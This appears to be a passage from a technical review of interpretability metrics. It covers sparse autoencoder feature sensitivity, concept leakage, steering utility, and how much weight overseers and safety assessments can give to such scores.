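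### Predicting a unit's response to new inputs

An overseer who relies on a unit as a detector has to know when it will be active. People usually name a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at texts that activate it. Those texts do not show how often the feature stays inactive when the concept is present.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this in four steps:

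1. Collect 15 text excerpts that activate the feature.
2. Have a language model write ten new texts like them, without giving it a description of the feature.
3. Run the new texts through the model under study.
4. Count the share that activates the feature, which is its *sensitivity*.

In an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the features that could be tested had a description score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the matching texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Across all the tested features, the correlation between sensitivity and the description score was only 0.24.

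A poor generated text could make a good feature look insensitive, so annotators rated texts that had activated a feature and texts that had failed to, without knowing which were which. They judged 79 per cent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that had activated the feature. This supports the method, although one of the researchers helped with the annotation.

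Tian and colleagues write that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but the 82 features with poor sensitivity are about 6 per cent of the 1,347. Chance also affects this count, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still respond to five texts or fewer. Chance cannot explain the 23 worst cases, because at that sensitivity we would expect fewer than one feature to respond to two texts or fewer.

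The true figure may be higher than 6 per cent, because the test excluded features that were rare or needed long passages of context. Only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed these filters. Larger autoencoders also had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Finer features may therefore be less reliable detectors.

If a description score uses randomly chosen inactive texts, it can miss cases where the feature fails to activate on text about its concept. Few random texts will be about that concept, so the test will include few of these cases. MIG and DCI would reflect them if the concept had labels, but for most features it has none.

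### Changing behaviour through a unit

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of concept bottleneck models with nearly the same accuracy. They replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones and measured how far the accuracy of the final answer fell short of a predictor trained on true concepts:

| Data set | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
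| TabularToy (artificial numbers) | Less leakage | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| | More leakage | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | Less leakage | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| | More leakage | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | Less leakage | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| | More leakage | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

In the last row, a person who entered only correct values would ruin the predictions of a model that had been right every time. The researchers picked these pairs to show a clear contrast, so the table doesn't show how common such failures are. Across eight data settings, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. CTL is therefore a useful warning, but it can't replace running the intervention.

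A model can also get a low leakage score because it bypasses its concepts when predicting the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for a type called ECBM, which predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. ECBM's concept units therefore did not have to carry extra information, and an overseer who trusted them as the basis of the answer would be mistaken. The comparison used a single training run per model.

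Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with better description scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated each steered text on whether it expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, from 0 to 2, so a text that failed completely on any one of them got a low score.

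The researchers compared the autoencoders in pairs. Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. This is the share of pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside, an overseer who chose the more interpretable of two autoencoders would therefore choose the better one for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

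The relation was strongest, at 0.54, for autoencoders with about 50 active features per token. It was slightly negative for the two least sparse groups, but with only 15 autoencoders in each group, this could easily be due to chance. The average steering scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Selecting features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40.

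Wang and colleagues then found a correlation of −0.069 between interpretability and the improvement from this selection. This correlation uses the percentage gain rather than the final steering score, so it does not support their conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. For example, an autoencoder that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200 per cent, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.45 gains 125 per cent but steers better.

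The study also compares averages for whole autoencoders, so an overseer can't use it to tell whether a particular feature with a good description will steer well. A good steering score doesn't rule out unwanted changes to other concepts, which Mueller and colleagues measured separately.

### How far one high score should move an overseer

Even for the question of meaning, a high score has to be much more common among units that people can read than among units they can't. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's units are readable, and a high score occurs for 90 per cent of the readable units and 45 per cent of the unreadable ones. Among 1,000 units:

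- 300 are readable, and 270 of them have a high score.
- 700 are unreadable, and 315 of them have a high score.

Of the 585 high-scoring units, 270 are readable. A high score therefore raises the chance that a unit is readable from 30 to 46 per cent, but most high-scoring units are still unreadable. How much a high score raises the odds depends on the ratio between the 90 per cent of readable units that score high and the 45 per cent of unreadable units that do. That ratio is 2, so the odds double from 3:7 to 6:7.

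A low score is more useful to the overseer in this example. Only 30 of the 415 low-scoring units (about 7 per cent) are readable, so discarding all 415 would lose little.

A different kind of evidence can help more than a slightly higher score. Suppose the overseer next asks people to predict when each high-scoring unit will be active, and suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 per cent of the readable units pass this test but only 5 per cent of the unreadable ones do. About 216 readable and 16 unreadable units would pass, so a unit that passed would have a 93 per cent chance of being readable. Researchers would need to test far more units with people than Ross and colleagues did in their slider experiments, including units with both high and low scores, to replace the invented percentages with real ones.

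### When the score becomes the target

Selection weakens a score even if nobody intends to cheat. Van der Ben and colleagues found that some description scores change a lot with the random draw of example texts. Suppose a developer makes three independent draws for each unit in the invented example and reports the best result. An unreadable unit now has a probability of

1 − 0.55³ ≈ 0.83

of getting at least one high score, and a readable unit is almost certain to get one. The chance that a high-scoring unit is readable falls from 46 to 34 per cent, which is hardly above the original 30. The units themselves haven't changed.

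Training on a score can have a stronger effect, because it changes the units. It rewards any change that raises the score, even one that doesn't make a unit easier to understand. Mahinpei and colleagues examined *concept whitening*, a method that aligns units with concepts and removes the correlations between units. The trained representation met all three purity criteria proposed with the method, but a classifier could still predict each of the three concepts in the test from any of the units.

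Two gaps in the criteria made this possible. First, the criteria summarised each unit's many values in a single number, while the rest of the model used all of them. Second, removing correlation doesn't remove dependence. If one variable is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square, their correlation is 0, although the first determines the second.

A developer may have good reasons to train for disentanglement, but a score used in training or selection is no longer independent evidence that the training worked. That evidence has to come from a measurement the developer used for neither, preferably one with different weaknesses, such as an intervention or a test with human participants.

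### Using scores in development and in safety assessments

The scores are useful in everyday development. Once a data set has labels, a program can compute MIG or DCI for thousands of models without recruiting participants. Another team can repeat the calculation if it knows the settings. When two models are scored with the same labels, data and settings, the difference between their scores is easier to interpret than either score alone.

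The scores can help a person notice that a new version has started to blend two concepts, or decide which units to examine more closely. Parisini and colleagues propose using their leakage scores similarly to find how much weight training should give to the concept labels. Too little weight increased leakage, while too much could harm the model's answers or increase leakage again.

A safety assessment needs more evidence about a unit, since it may rely on the unit's name in its argument. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. A developer might report that this feature stayed inactive throughout a set of test conversations and conclude that the model did not register any request as harmful. A high description score would support the feature's name, but the conclusion depends on the feature's sensitivity, measured on harmful requests like those in the test.

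Using many conversations does not necessarily make up for low sensitivity. If a feature missed half of all harmful requests at random, it would almost never miss 20 in a row. But its failures may have a common cause. For example, a more specific feature for requests about weapons might activate in its place, as in the feature absorption described earlier. The general feature could then miss all 20 requests if they were about weapons.

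If the developer instead claims that suppressing the feature made the model safer, sensitivity is not enough evidence either. The assessment would have to show how the model's answers to new harmful requests changed, what else changed, and whether suppressing a random feature of similar strength had the same effect.
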